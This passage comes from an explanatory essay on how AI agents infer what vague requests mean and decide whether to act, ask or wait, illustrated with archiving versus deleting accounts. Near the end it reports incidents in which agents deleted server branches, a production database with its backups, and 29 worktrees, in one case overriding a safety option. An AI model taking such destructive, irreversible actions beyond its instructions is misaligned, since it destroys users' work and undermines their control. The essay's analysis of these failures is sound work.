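If any check fails, the program blocks the action, and the agent can ask the user. If the agent proposes to delete every account with no login for twelve months, deletion may pass the tool check, but the second check should fail because Ana never mentioned twelve months. If the agent instead proposes to delete the closed accounts, it can use the database to find out which accounts are closed. The third check should then detect that her words fit archiving them equally well.

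She and colleagues compared this program with a single prompt that asked a model whether an action was misaligned, using 11 models for each method. On 148 records of agents that had acted on incomplete information, the program missed an average of 2.1% of the misaligned cases, while the single prompt missed 44.3%. On 62 records with a wider mix of errors, the program missed 18.7% and the single prompt 32.4%. The program also interrupted fewer of the 326 successful jobs, 13.0% against 31.2%. It interrupted slightly more of the 34 records with nothing to correct, 14.5% against 10.9%, but 34 records are too few to show a real difference. The checks cost about one cent per case with commercial models.

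The program is limited by starting from the agent's own plan, as She and colleagues acknowledge. If the plan is to "clean up the closed accounts", the third check can find both archiving and deleting as possible readings. But if the agent has already written "delete the closed accounts", archiving no longer fits the plan, and the program may approve the deletion.

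## Working out which reading this person intends

Once an agent has listed the possible readings of Ana's request, it has to estimate how likely each one is. For each reading, it needs to know how likely Ana would be to use these words if that was what she wanted, and how likely she is to want it in this situation. Multiplying the two numbers, then scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the probability of each reading. This is Bayes' rule:

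P(goal | words, person, situation) ∝ P(words | goal, person) × P(goal | person, situation)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose Ana writes in a thread about the sales team's lists, where archiving is the most likely job. When she wants something deleted, she nearly always types "delete", so she seldom uses "clean up" for that. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

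| Goal | How likely here | How likely Ana is to say "clean up" for it | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Delete | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Merge duplicates | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 13% |

Now suppose Ben sends the same message in the same thread. He says "clean up" 60% of the time when he wants something deleted and only 10% of the time when he wants it archived. The probability that he wants deletion is then 67%, although the situation is the same. The situation can also outweigh the words, as when the man in Grice's example calls for a "pump" at a fire.

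The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers it needs are hard to get. For example, no company keeps a record of how often Ana would say "clean up" if she wanted duplicates merged.

### What the speaker could have said instead

A listener can estimate how likely someone is to use certain words by considering what else they could have said. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), describe the Rational Speech Acts model, which turns Grice's account of conversation into a calculation. In their example, one face has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker says, "My friend has glasses." The listener knows that her only alternative was "My friend has a hat." Her statement is true of two faces, but people tend to choose the one with only glasses.

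The model reaches the same answer in three steps:

1. An imaginary literal listener takes each sentence at face value. "Hat" fits one face, which gets a probability of 1. "Glasses" fits two, which get 1/2 each.
2. The speaker prefers sentences that would help this literal listener. If her friend has only glasses, she has to say "glasses", because "hat" would be false. If her friend has both, "hat" scores 1 and "glasses" scores 1/2, so she says "glasses" with probability ½ ÷ (1 + ½) = 1/3.
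3. The real listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker. If each face was equally likely at the start, the one with only glasses now has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

The speaker chooses an utterance u for a state of the world w according to P(u | w) ∝ P_literal(w | u)^α. The exponent α measures how reliably she picks the most informative sentence. The steps above use α = 1. Setting α to 4 raises the listener's confidence from 75% to 94%.

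The same arithmetic applies to Ana's request if "clean up" can mean either archiving or deleting. If the only other thing she might have typed is "delete", the model gives archiving 75%, because she would probably have typed "delete" if she had meant it. If the only alternative is "archive", the model gives deletion 75% for the same reason. If she might have typed either, the two effects cancel out and each reading gets 50%. The answer depends on which words the agent thinks she was choosing between, and Goodman and Frank list how people work out the alternatives as an open question. Ana's old messages would help the agent identify hers. If she has typed "delete" fifty times and never "archive", the first calculation is the right one, and she more likely means archiving.

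The model predicts people's judgements well in simple games. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank review, participants divided $100 between the shapes a speaker might have meant, and their average bets closely matched the model's predictions. But most people don't reason much further than the three steps. In puzzles that require more layers of "she thinks that I think", participants mostly did no better than chance, though about 15% did better in one study.

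Real speakers are also less economical than the model's speaker. They often say "glasses and no hat" when "glasses" would do. An agent that assumes every choice of words has a purpose will sometimes mistake habit for intent. People who had begun calling a shoe "the pennyloafer" to tell it apart from other shoes often kept doing so when it was the only shoe left. The chatbot users in the study by Zhu and colleagues similarly kept using their early phrasings.

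### When the meanings of the words are uncertain

So far, the listener knows exactly what each word can mean. Goodman and Frank describe an extension in which the listener works out the speaker's meaning and some fact about the speaker at the same time:

P(w, s | u) ∝ P(u | w, s) × P(s) × P(w)

Here s can stand for the topic the speaker has in mind or for what she means by a word. If a friend says her kettle cost $1,000, a listener can conclude that she is complaining about the price, because she is more likely to be complaining than to have paid that much. For a vague word such as "tall", s is the height at which the word starts to apply. A high threshold makes "tall" more informative but less likely to be true, and the model balances the two. An agent could treat "old" the same way. If only three accounts have been unused for ten years, a manager who asks the agent to clean up the old accounts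 probably has a lower threshold in mind.

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, worked out what happens when the listener is unsure about the dictionary itself. In their example, a speaker who has seen the results of an exam says that some of the students passed. The listener considers three meanings that "some" might have for her, calculates how she would speak under each, and averages. With the three meanings equally likely, "all" as the alternative and α set to 1, the figures are:

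| What "some" might mean | Chance she says it if all passed | Chance she says it if only some passed |
|---|---|---|
| At least some, possibly all | 1/3 | 1 |
| Some but not all | 0 | 1 |
| All | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | 5/6 | 2 |

If the two results were equally likely beforehand, the probability that some students failed is 2 ÷ (2 + 5/6), or about 71%. (Bergen and colleagues also give the speaker a phrase that is true whatever happened but takes more effort to say. Including it barely changes the result.) The listener is much less certain what the word means, since the most likely of the three meanings, "at least some", has a probability of only 47%. Likewise, an agent can be fairly sure that Ana wants the accounts archived without knowing whether "clean up" means "archive" to her or "tidy in any suitable way".

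Bergen and colleagues also used the model to explain why people take a roundabout phrase to mean something unusual. In the basic model, two phrases with the same literal meaning get the same interpretation, even if one takes more effort to say. When the listener in the model is unsure what the phrases mean, the listener comes to associate the longer one with the less likely situation. If Ana always types "clean up" and one day writes "carry out a cleaning-up exercise", she may want something different from the usual job.

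Bergen and colleagues consider only narrower versions of a word's standard meaning, which limits how well their method applies to requests. Archiving and deleting are both narrower versions of "clean up". But when Ana's department starts calling the accounts of a company it has bought "the old accounts", that isn't a narrower version of "old", because some of those accounts may be new. An agent can learn this usage only from Ana or people like her.

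### One person's usage and everyone else's

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, set out a model of this kind of learning. It is hierarchical, meaning that it describes people at two levels. At the top is a community with its usual meanings. Below it are individuals, each with their own version of those meanings, which the model treats as drawn from the community's. A doctor, for example, can expect most patients to know what "dog" means, but should be less sure that a new patient understands "sclerotic aorta". If Θ stands for the community's usage, φ for one person's, and D for what the listener has observed of that person, then:

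P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The last two factors represent what the listener expects of a stranger. The first adds the evidence about this person. As that evidence accumulates, the listener relies more on it and less on the community's habits.

How quickly this should happen depends on how much people differ. Suppose "clean up" means "archive" 60% of the time in Ben's company, but Ben has used it three times and meant "delete" every time. For a choice between two meanings, statisticians often use a Beta distribution to describe how personal habits vary. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a ÷ (a + b). The agent adds 1 to a each time Ben means "archive" and 1 to b each time he means "delete".

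Beta(6, 4) and Beta(1.2, 0.8) both have a mean of 0.6. In the first, most people are fairly close to that average. In the second, people differ widely, and many of them nearly always mean one thing or nearly always mean the other. The estimated probability that Ben means "archive" next time is:

| What the agent has seen | People are alike: Beta(6, 4) | People differ widely: Beta(1.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
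| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ben meant "delete" once | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Ben meant "delete" three times | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Ben meant "delete" ten times | 0.30 | 0.10 |

After three deletions, a = 6 and b = 7 in the first column, so the estimate is 6/13, or 0.46, and the agent is almost undecided. In the second column, the same three deletions give an estimate of 1.2/5, or 0.24, which leaves the agent fairly confident.

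The agent can find out which assumption suits the company by checking how consistent each person is. If a hundred of Ben's colleagues each used "clean up" five times, about 15 of them would mean the same thing every time under Beta(6, 4), compared with about 36 under Beta(1.2, 0.8). The experiment on finches supports the second assumption for concepts in general, because people were consistent in their own answers but often differed from one another.

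These estimates are for an ordinary day. If Ben writes in a thread about moving records to the archive, the agent has to take that into account. Suppose he is five times as likely to write there when he wants archiving as when he wants deletion. The estimate of 0.24 for archiving is odds of 0.24 to 0.76. Multiplying by five gives about 1.6 to 1, so archiving becomes the better guess, at 61%.

Hawkins and colleagues compare their model with two simpler ones. An agent that pools everybody's requests, including 60 archivings and 40 deletions from other people, would put the probability that Ben means "archive" at 60/103, or 0.58, and would go on misinterpreting his requests for months. An agent that keeps only a separate record for each person would learn Ben's habits quickly but would have no information about Ana on her first day. In a simulation in *Generalizing meanings from partners to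 populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020), a listener with the hierarchical model met several partners who all used a word in the same way. Its initial accuracy was 50% (chance) with the first partner and about 75% with the fourth.

People also change, so the model can give recent observations more weight. In some of the simulations, each observation counts for 80% as much as the one after it. If Ben means "delete" three times and then "archive" once, an agent that starts from Beta(1.2, 0.8) and counts all four equally gives "archive" a probability of 0.37. Discounting the older requests raises that to 0.44. The discount helps if Ben has changed his usage but makes the agent overreact if the last request was an exception.

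### How people adapt to one another

Human listeners seem to do something similar. In an older experiment that Hawkins and colleagues describe, people repeatedly described abstract figures to a partner. A pair might start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and shorten it to "martini" within a few rounds. When a new partner took over, speakers went back to long descriptions. They evidently thought of the short name as shared with the first partner.

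Hawkins and colleagues tested what happens when people change partners several times. They put 92 people into groups of four, and each person played the game with the other three in turn. Descriptions got shorter as a pair kept playing and longer again when the partner changed. But the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first one for the previous partner, and members of a group increasingly used the same words, even when they weren't currently playing together. Only the hierarchical model predicted all of these results.

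Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that practice might explain part of the result, since people could have become better at describing the shapes. Their best evidence against this explanation is that different groups settled on different words, which practice alone wouldn't produce.

Listeners also adapt to the way a particular person uses words for probability. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen (2020) had participants watch an adult describe a gumball machine using words like "might" and "probably". When 60% of the gumballs are blue, some people would say "You might get a blue one" and others "You'll probably get a blue one". After briefly hearing a particular speaker, participants changed what they expected that speaker to say and how they interpreted the speaker's later statements. If Ana tells an agent to flag customers who will "probably" leave, the agent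 could similarly use her earlier forecasts to estimate what percentage she means.

Listeners can keep such expectations separate for different people, according to the first experiment in *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*. But *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* found that some listeners adapt much less than others, and linked the difference to how well they update what they hold in working memory. An agent with a stored record for each user wouldn't have that particular difficulty.

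In the game with the figures, both players learned after every turn which figure the speaker had meant and which one the listener had chosen. Hawkins and colleagues point out that without some feedback like this, people can only rely on what they expected at the start. The agent may not get such feedback, because Ana may never check which accounts it moved.

### Evidence from what people do

People's actions also show what they want, and working out which goal would make those actions sensible is called inverse planning. Suppose the wording of Ana's request makes archiving and deleting equally likely, but she raised the archive's storage limit ten minutes earlier. If she would do that before 30% of archiving jobs and 2% of deletions, the probability that she means archiving rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%.

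*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) described the situation as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. It is meant to learn her desires without adopting them, so if it finds that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her one.

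Because both players benefit when the robot understands, the person also has a reason to act informatively. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best behaviour for someone teaching a robot can differ from the best way to do the task alone. For example, Ana could demonstrate by archiving a busy customer's account that closed last week, which would rule out Ben's reading of "old". An account that its owner closed years ago would be a poor choice, because it is both closed and inactive, so it fits both readings.

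*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from both her words and her actions. In one setting, people collect keys to open doors and reach gems. A request for a key may fit several keys, but the direction in which the person is walking can show which door she wants to open. For each possible goal, the assistant works out plans she might be following. It checks how well her movements fit each plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to give her instruction if she were following that plan. It then chooses the action that most reduces the expected effort of reaching her goal, given how likely each goal is.

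This assistant was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a program that followed instructions literally, and versions that used only words or only actions. Its conclusions were also close to those of human raters. But the tests used small worlds with known rules and a short list of goals. An office doesn't come with either, so the agent would first have to find the possible goals, and it could miss the right one.

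### Goals and mistakes

Inverse planning works only if the agent knows how people's actions relate to their goals. Suppose Ben deletes the account of a customer who orders by phone. He may want to be rid of phone customers or may have forgotten that they exist, and the deletion is the same either way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two. Three explanations therefore fit everything Ben has ever done:

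- He is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he does.
- He is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of what he does.
- He wants nothing, and his planner produces the behaviour anyway.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here, because explanations like these three are about as simple as any that fit. A realistic account, in which Ben has ordinary goals and failings, is likely to be more complicated. More data wouldn't help either, since the absurd explanations would fit the new data too.

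Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add assumptions that behaviour can't supply. People still understand one another all the time because they share many of these assumptions. For example, they assume that someone who deletes an account, says "Oh no" and restores it has made a mistake. An agent can make the same assumption if somebody builds it in or the agent learns it from human writing, but it will sometimes be wrong. A person may restore an account because a colleague complained and still think that deleting it was right.

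The proof is also less worrying for an agent choosing between three readings of a sentence than for one inferring everything Ben values. The agent already assumes that Ben uses words roughly as other people do and isn't trying to harm his own company. It can estimate how often he slips by looking at jobs where his goal was clear, though he may slip more often on unfamiliar ones. These assumptions rule out absurd explanations, but they don't settle whether Ben meant to delete the phone customer. No number of similar deletions will settle it either if he forgot about phone customers every time.

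### Systems that use a person's history

Two systems from 2026 apply some of these ideas. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to choose the right purpose from a list. The tasks were to identify why a reader highlighted a passage, why someone posted on the Chinese social network Weibo, or what a scripted character meant by a line of dialogue. The models could answer directly or first search the same person's earlier records. To search, a model wrote one or more guesses about the purpose and looked for past records with a similar explanation.

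The share of correct answers for the strongest of the three models was:

| Task | Never searching | Always searching | Searching when the model chose to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages | 48.7% | 45.4% | 51.5% |
| Dialogue | 67.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Weibo posts | 75.5% | 77.2% | 79.6% |

Always consulting the history made the model less accurate on two of the three tasks. When it could choose, it consulted the history for 12% of the highlights, 20% of the lines of dialogue and 45% of the posts. Consulting it just as often but at random would have been about three points less accurate, so the model had learned something about when a history is useful.

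It learned this from a reward that depended on how hard each example was. In training, the model tried every example eight times. If α is the share of correct attempts, the reward favoured searching the history only when this was more accurate than answering directly by more than α − ½. When seven of the eight attempts were right, searching had to beat answering directly by more than 37.5 percentage points. When only one was right, searching could be almost 37.5 points less accurate and still earn a higher reward, which encouraged the model to search on examples it usually got wrong.

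A person's history can help a model interpret their words or mislead it. "You are really good" might be sarcastic, but four earlier records of the same character praising people helped the model interpret it correctly. When another character said "Just do nothing" as advice, records full of denials led the model to interpret it as opposition. When a reader highlighted "cyber kill chain" to get a definition, the model found a nearly identical earlier highlight and wrongly inferred that the reader wanted the history of the idea.

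These results don't show how much of the gain came from knowing the person. Each past record included its correct label, so a search also gave the model worked examples of how the annotators used the labels. Another reader's records might have helped just as much, and Liu, Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone by tapping its screen. It drew on two months of records from 91 people and made 775 requests vague by leaving out preferences that could be inferred from the person's history. On average, the agents chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a swipe, only slightly less often with vague requests, but without the missing details they might open the wrong app. The model Qwen3-VL scored 52.9 with complete requests and 26.6 with vague ones on a measure that gives extra weight to early steps,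 where such a mistake spoils everything after it.

Lyu and colleagues then gave the model a memory called HIM-Agent. It groups a person's past requests by their wording and by the sequence of taps that followed, updates the groups daily, and supplies the most typical request and actions from the relevant group. The score rose to 42.3, recovering about 60% of the points lost to vague requests, compared with 35.4 from simply retrieving relevant past records. The share of correct individual steps improved much less, from 20.6% to 24.0%, and was only 26.7% with complete requests. A good memory can therefore help an agent start correctly without making it much better at the remaining steps.

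The researchers also chose requests whose missing details the history could supply, so the test shows how well an agent uses a relevant history. An agent in ordinary use would often have no such history. Guessing what people want when they haven't asked for anything is harder still. Using the same memory, GPT-5.1 offered help in 49% of the situations where the person needed none.

### Short and misleading histories

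Lyu and colleagues list the lack of history for new users as a limitation. The hierarchical model gives an agent a reasonable first estimate of what Ben means by "clean up", but until the agent has seen him use the phrase, that estimate is based only on how other people use it.

A long history can also be uninformative. Suppose Ana has asked for a clean-up ten times, and every account she closed had also been inactive for a year. All ten jobs fit both "closed" and "inactive", so the agent can't learn from them which she means. In another experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, pairs of people named shapes by choosing from a list of made-up words, and the meanings they gave the words came to reflect the differences that mattered in the game. The agent should therefore count only the past jobs where the readings would have led to different results, which may be far fewer than ten.

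The agent also has to be careful about what it counts as confirmation. If it wrongly deletes Ana's accounts and treats her silence as approval, it will record that she meant "delete". If it starts from Beta(1.2, 0.8), two unnoticed mistakes would lower its estimate that she means "archive" from 0.60 to 0.30, although she has always meant "archive". An agent can avoid this by learning only from explicit corrections and from results it knows she has looked at. It will then learn more slowly, but it will record fewer of its own mistakes as her intentions.

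### Guessing from a group

When an agent knows little about a person, it can use what it knows about people like them. Hawkins and colleagues note that their model could include smaller communities between the individual and the population. If most of the privacy team means "delete" by "clean up", the agent can reasonably start by assuming that a new member does too.

An agent that assumes the members of a group are alike is slow to learn that one of them differs from the rest. Suppose Ana joins the privacy team, where only 20% of requests to "clean up" mean "archive" and the rest mean "delete". Her first three requests all mean "archive", and the agent learns this each time. If it started with Beta(2, 8), which assumes that team members are alike, its estimate that she means "archive" rises only to 5/13, or 0.38, so it would still guess "delete". If it started with Beta(0.4, 1.6), which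 has the same mean but allows for wide differences between members, its estimate rises to 3.4/5, or 0.68, and it would guess "archive".

Assuming wide differences therefore reduces the harm of stereotyping, but it doesn't help with a person's first request, and it doesn't settle which groups an agent may use. Ana's job is part of the situation she is writing in, and a human colleague would take it into account. Her age or nationality might also correlate with how she uses a word. But an agent that relied on them would serve some people worse than their colleagues because of who they are, and those people would probably never find out why. A developer can leave such information out, although a model may still infer it from someone's name or writing style.

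### Privacy

Everything an agent learns about a person's usage comes from records of what that person has said and done. The phone users in the study by Lyu and colleagues had agreed to let their data be collected and had instructions not to upload anything private. An employee whose company connects an agent to its email may have had no such choice. Ben also wants the company to hold less personal data, and an agent that keeps all his messages to understand that request adds to that data.

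Lyu and colleagues suggest keeping the data on the user's own device, or training models without collecting everybody's records in one place. An agent can also store less. The estimate for Ben needs only two numbers, zero archivings and three deletions, so the agent could delete the messages after counting them. But it could then no longer check whether those three requests were about the same kind of account as the new one, and the results from *IntPro* suggest that this kind of detail determines whether a history helps or misleads.

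## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Even a good estimate of what Ana or Ben means leaves some doubt. The agent can often remove it by asking, but every question interrupts somebody, and an agent that asks about everything saves its principal little work.

### What a question is worth

An agent should ask when the answer would, on average, prevent more loss than the question causes. Suppose the agent knows which accounts the person means and is unsure only whether to archive or delete them. Deleting them when the person wanted them archived causes a loss of 100, because nobody can recover the records. Archiving them when the person wanted them deleted causes a loss of 5, because somebody has to notice and finish the job. Asking a question causes a loss of 2. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter.

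The agent thinks Ana is 70% likely to mean "archive" and Ben is 90% likely to mean "delete". The expected cost of each choice is:

| Choice | Ana (70% "archive") | Ben (90% "delete") |
|---|---|---|
| Archive now | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Delete now | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Ask, then do what the person says | 2 | 2 |

The agent should archive Ana's accounts without asking, but it should ask Ben, even though it is more confident about what he means. Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below some threshold. Confidence measures how likely a mistake is but not how much harm it would do, so no threshold gives the right result for both people. With a threshold of 80%, the agent would ask Ana unnecessarily and delete Ben's accounts without asking. A threshold above 90% would make it ask both of them, and one below 70% would make it ask neither.

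Decision theorists worked out the general rule in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents. Written in terms of losses, the value of a question is:

VoI = min_a E[L(a)] − E_y( min_a E[L(a) | y] )

Here L(a) is the loss from taking action a, E is an average weighted by probability, and y is the person's answer. The left-hand term is the expected loss from the best action the agent could take now. The right-hand term is the expected loss from the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. If answers are always correct, the right-hand term is zero, so the value of asking is 1.5 in Ana's case and 4.5 in Ben's. The agent asks when this value is greater than the loss from asking.

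With these values, asking is best when the probability of "delete" is between 40% and 98%. This range is wide, so a rough estimate is usually enough, but an overconfident agent may delete when it should ask. If it puts the probability at 99%, it calculates an expected loss of only 1 from deleting and goes ahead. If "delete" is correct in only 90% of such cases, the expected loss is actually 10. Models often give the same wrong answer many times in a row, as Richter and Papadakis found with programs, so a developer has good reason to require confirmation before any permanent deletion, whatever the agent's estimate.

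Someone also has to estimate the harm a wrong action would do and the burden of a question. A developer could sort actions into a few classes, such as harmless, awkward to undo and permanent, and let the principal adjust them. The burden of a question varies, because a person's tenth interruption of the day is probably more annoying than the first. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

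In their experiments, the best confidence threshold depended heavily on the penalty for asking a question. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to identify an animal or a patient's disease by asking yes-or-no questions, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. The best threshold was 0.9 when the penalty was small and 0.5 when it was ten times larger. When that larger penalty was doubled, it was best not to ask at all. The value-of-information method needed no such tuning, and across all the experiments it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it depends on how well the model estimates what it will learn from a question, and at the highest penalty it still asked some questions and scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0.

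### Information that changes nothing

Some systems instead choose the question with the greatest information gain, meaning the expected fall in entropy. This can lead them to ask about the wrong thing. Suppose four names for the archive folder are equally likely, so the agent's uncertainty about the name is 2 bits. The agent also thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben wants the accounts archived and a 90% chance that he wants them deleted, which is only 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Asking about the folder name would yield about four times as much information, but the answer has no value if Ben doesn't care about the name.

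*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) makes the same distinction in a test for agents. It turns each task into an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested their method, REVOIR, which estimates how much each clarifying question would improve the result. When GPT-5.4-mini answered ambiguous factual questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty produced answers about as good as REVOIR's, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

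### When the answer may be wrong

Ben might misread the question or click the wrong button. If 5% of his answers were wrong, the agent would sometimes delete accounts he wanted to keep, which adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 to the expected cost. It would also sometimes archive accounts he wanted deleted, which adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225. Together, these errors raise the expected cost of asking from 2 to about 2.7, still well below the 4.5 for archiving without asking. Asking remains worthwhile until about 17% of answers are wrong.

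The same 5% chance of error makes a single question to Ana worthless, even if asking has no downside. If she answered "delete", the probability that she really wanted the accounts archived would fall from 70% to about 11%. The expected loss would then be 10.9 for deleting them and 4.5 for archiving them, so the agent would do better to archive them whatever she said. In practice, an agent can't ignore a plain answer to its own question, but it can ask her to confirm. A second "delete" would bring the probability of a mistake below 1%, provided the same error didn't affect both answers, as it probably would if she clicked "Yes" out of habit.

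*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, covers the simpler case in which every mistake carries a loss of 1. If each question adds a loss of κ and a share ε of answers are wrong, an agent that always asks and follows the answer has an average loss of κ + ε. An agent that combines the answer with what it already knew can do better, as in Ana's case.

### How people decide

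People seem to follow the rule only roughly. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When participants didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if the list was short and to ask a question if it was long.

In a second experiment, about 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask a question first. Having two possible actions instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points, but a third made no further difference. Some possible mistakes were minor, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The risk of a serious mistake raised the rating by only 4.5 points.

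Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people ask in proportion to the loss they risk. The bartender scenes support this, but a simpler habit of asking whenever more than one action is possible explains the second experiment almost as well. Uncertainty raised the ratings about as much whether mistakes were minor or serious. The participants were only imagining the sledgehammer, and they might have been more careful with a real one. Still, an agent that learned when to ask by copying people could give too little weight to the stakes.

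### What else the agent can do

The agent can often take an action that is easy to reverse and let the person correct it. Suppose it archives Ben's accounts and tells him so. If he always reads the message, and having to reply "No, delete them" counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is less than the 2 for asking. If he notices only half the time, the expected loss rises to 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) = 2.7, and asking is better. Acting first is better only if he notices more than about 70% of the time.

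REVOIR takes such corrections into account. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested several methods with simulated users, with and without letting them correct wrong answers. With the smallest model tested, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when users could make corrections. The simulated users always checked the answer, but Ana may not look at her archive for months. If the archive erases everything after 90 days, she may notice too late to reverse the action.

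Some of the work may be the same whatever the person meant. Whether Ana wants the accounts archived or deleted, the agent has to find them and check for unpaid invoices. It can do this while she is in a meeting and ask her afterwards. By then it may not need to ask, for example because it found no accounts that fit her request.

The agent does have to stop before the readings diverge. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left details out of agents' instructions and supplied them at different points in the job. In one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% for agents that learned it three-tenths of the way through and 39% at seven-tenths, about the same as the 40% for agents that never learned it. Details about inputs, such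 as which data source to use, mattered less. The success rate was 46% for agents that learned them early, 33% for those that never learned them and 25% for those that learned them nine-tenths of the way through. Some of these figures come from only a few tasks, but they suggest that an agent should settle what the job is for before it starts and can leave some of the details until later.

A preview is most useful when people can recognise a mistake more easily than they can describe what they want. For example, Ana might think of the unpaid invoices only when she sees those accounts on a list. Few people will read 900 names, so the agent should give the total and list any surprising cases, such as a customer who placed an order yesterday.

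When an agent shows too many previews, users can stop checking them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this problem with permission requests from the company's programming agent, 93% of which users accept. Most of the actions may well have been fine, so the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests.

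For small choices with visible results, the agent can state its assumption and carry on. If Ana asks for a chart of the latest sales, it can make one for November and write "I've used November, the last complete month" underneath, which takes her a few seconds to read. A note like this wouldn't protect her against a permanent deletion, because she would read it only after the accounts were gone, like the DWIM users who learned of a correction after the command had run.

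Waiting is best when the action is permanent, the person can't answer yet and a delay would do little harm. If Ben sends his request and goes home, the accounts can stay where they are until morning. Waiting also makes sense when the missing information will arrive anyway, for example if his department is due to publish its new retention rules on Friday. If there is a deadline, the agent can take a reversible step that meets it, such as hiding the accounts from the sales team, but it shouldn't treat Ben's silence as permission to delete them.

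### Two clean-ups that went wrong

Ana's case closely resembles an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project, and programmers often keep some on their own computer and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic thinks the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

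According to the log, the agent deleted branches on a server because it misinterpreted an instruction, so there is good reason to count this as a misreading. But Anthropic also describes the agent as overeager, because it chose a destructive, irreversible action in response to a vague request. The agent could have started by deleting only the local copies of branches that were also on the server, since both readings include those and the user could have restored them. It could then have asked whether to delete the branches on the server too.

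Other deletions have different causes. An agent at the software company PocketOS deleted an entire database and its backups while trying to fix a credentials problem on its own, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. A better understanding of the request would probably not have saved the data.

*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes a misunderstanding that happened even though the agent had asked. Gaubert, a software engineer, had about 30 worktrees (separate working copies of a project) and asked Claude Code to remove one that was out of date. The agent did so, then offered to "clean up and remove the ones you don't need anymore". Gaubert replied, "Yeah go ahead," expecting the agent to work out which ones were out of date and perhaps show a list. It deleted all 29, including unfinished work that existed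 nowhere else.

Gaubert's explanation is that the agent took the reply literally. But the agent had offered to remove only the worktrees Gaubert no longer needed, and it didn't do that either, because it never checked which those were. It also used an option that turned off the software's protection for unsaved work.

### Wording the question

The agent's question failed because it repeated the words that needed explaining. Gaubert could say yes to "clean up" without learning what the agent meant by it. "Shall I clean up the old accounts?" would be just as useless to Ana.

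A better question describes the outcomes: "Should I move the 400 closed accounts to the archive, where you can restore them, or permanently delete the 900 accounts that nobody has used for a year?" Ana can answer this without knowing how the agent understands "clean up" or "old". She can see which accounts are involved, what will happen to them and whether she can change her mind later. The agent should also leave room for an answer it hasn't thought of. If Ana wanted duplicates merged but could only choose between archiving and deleting, her choice would mislead the agent.

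*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example of a clarifying question that is too vague. A user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. Another model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly.

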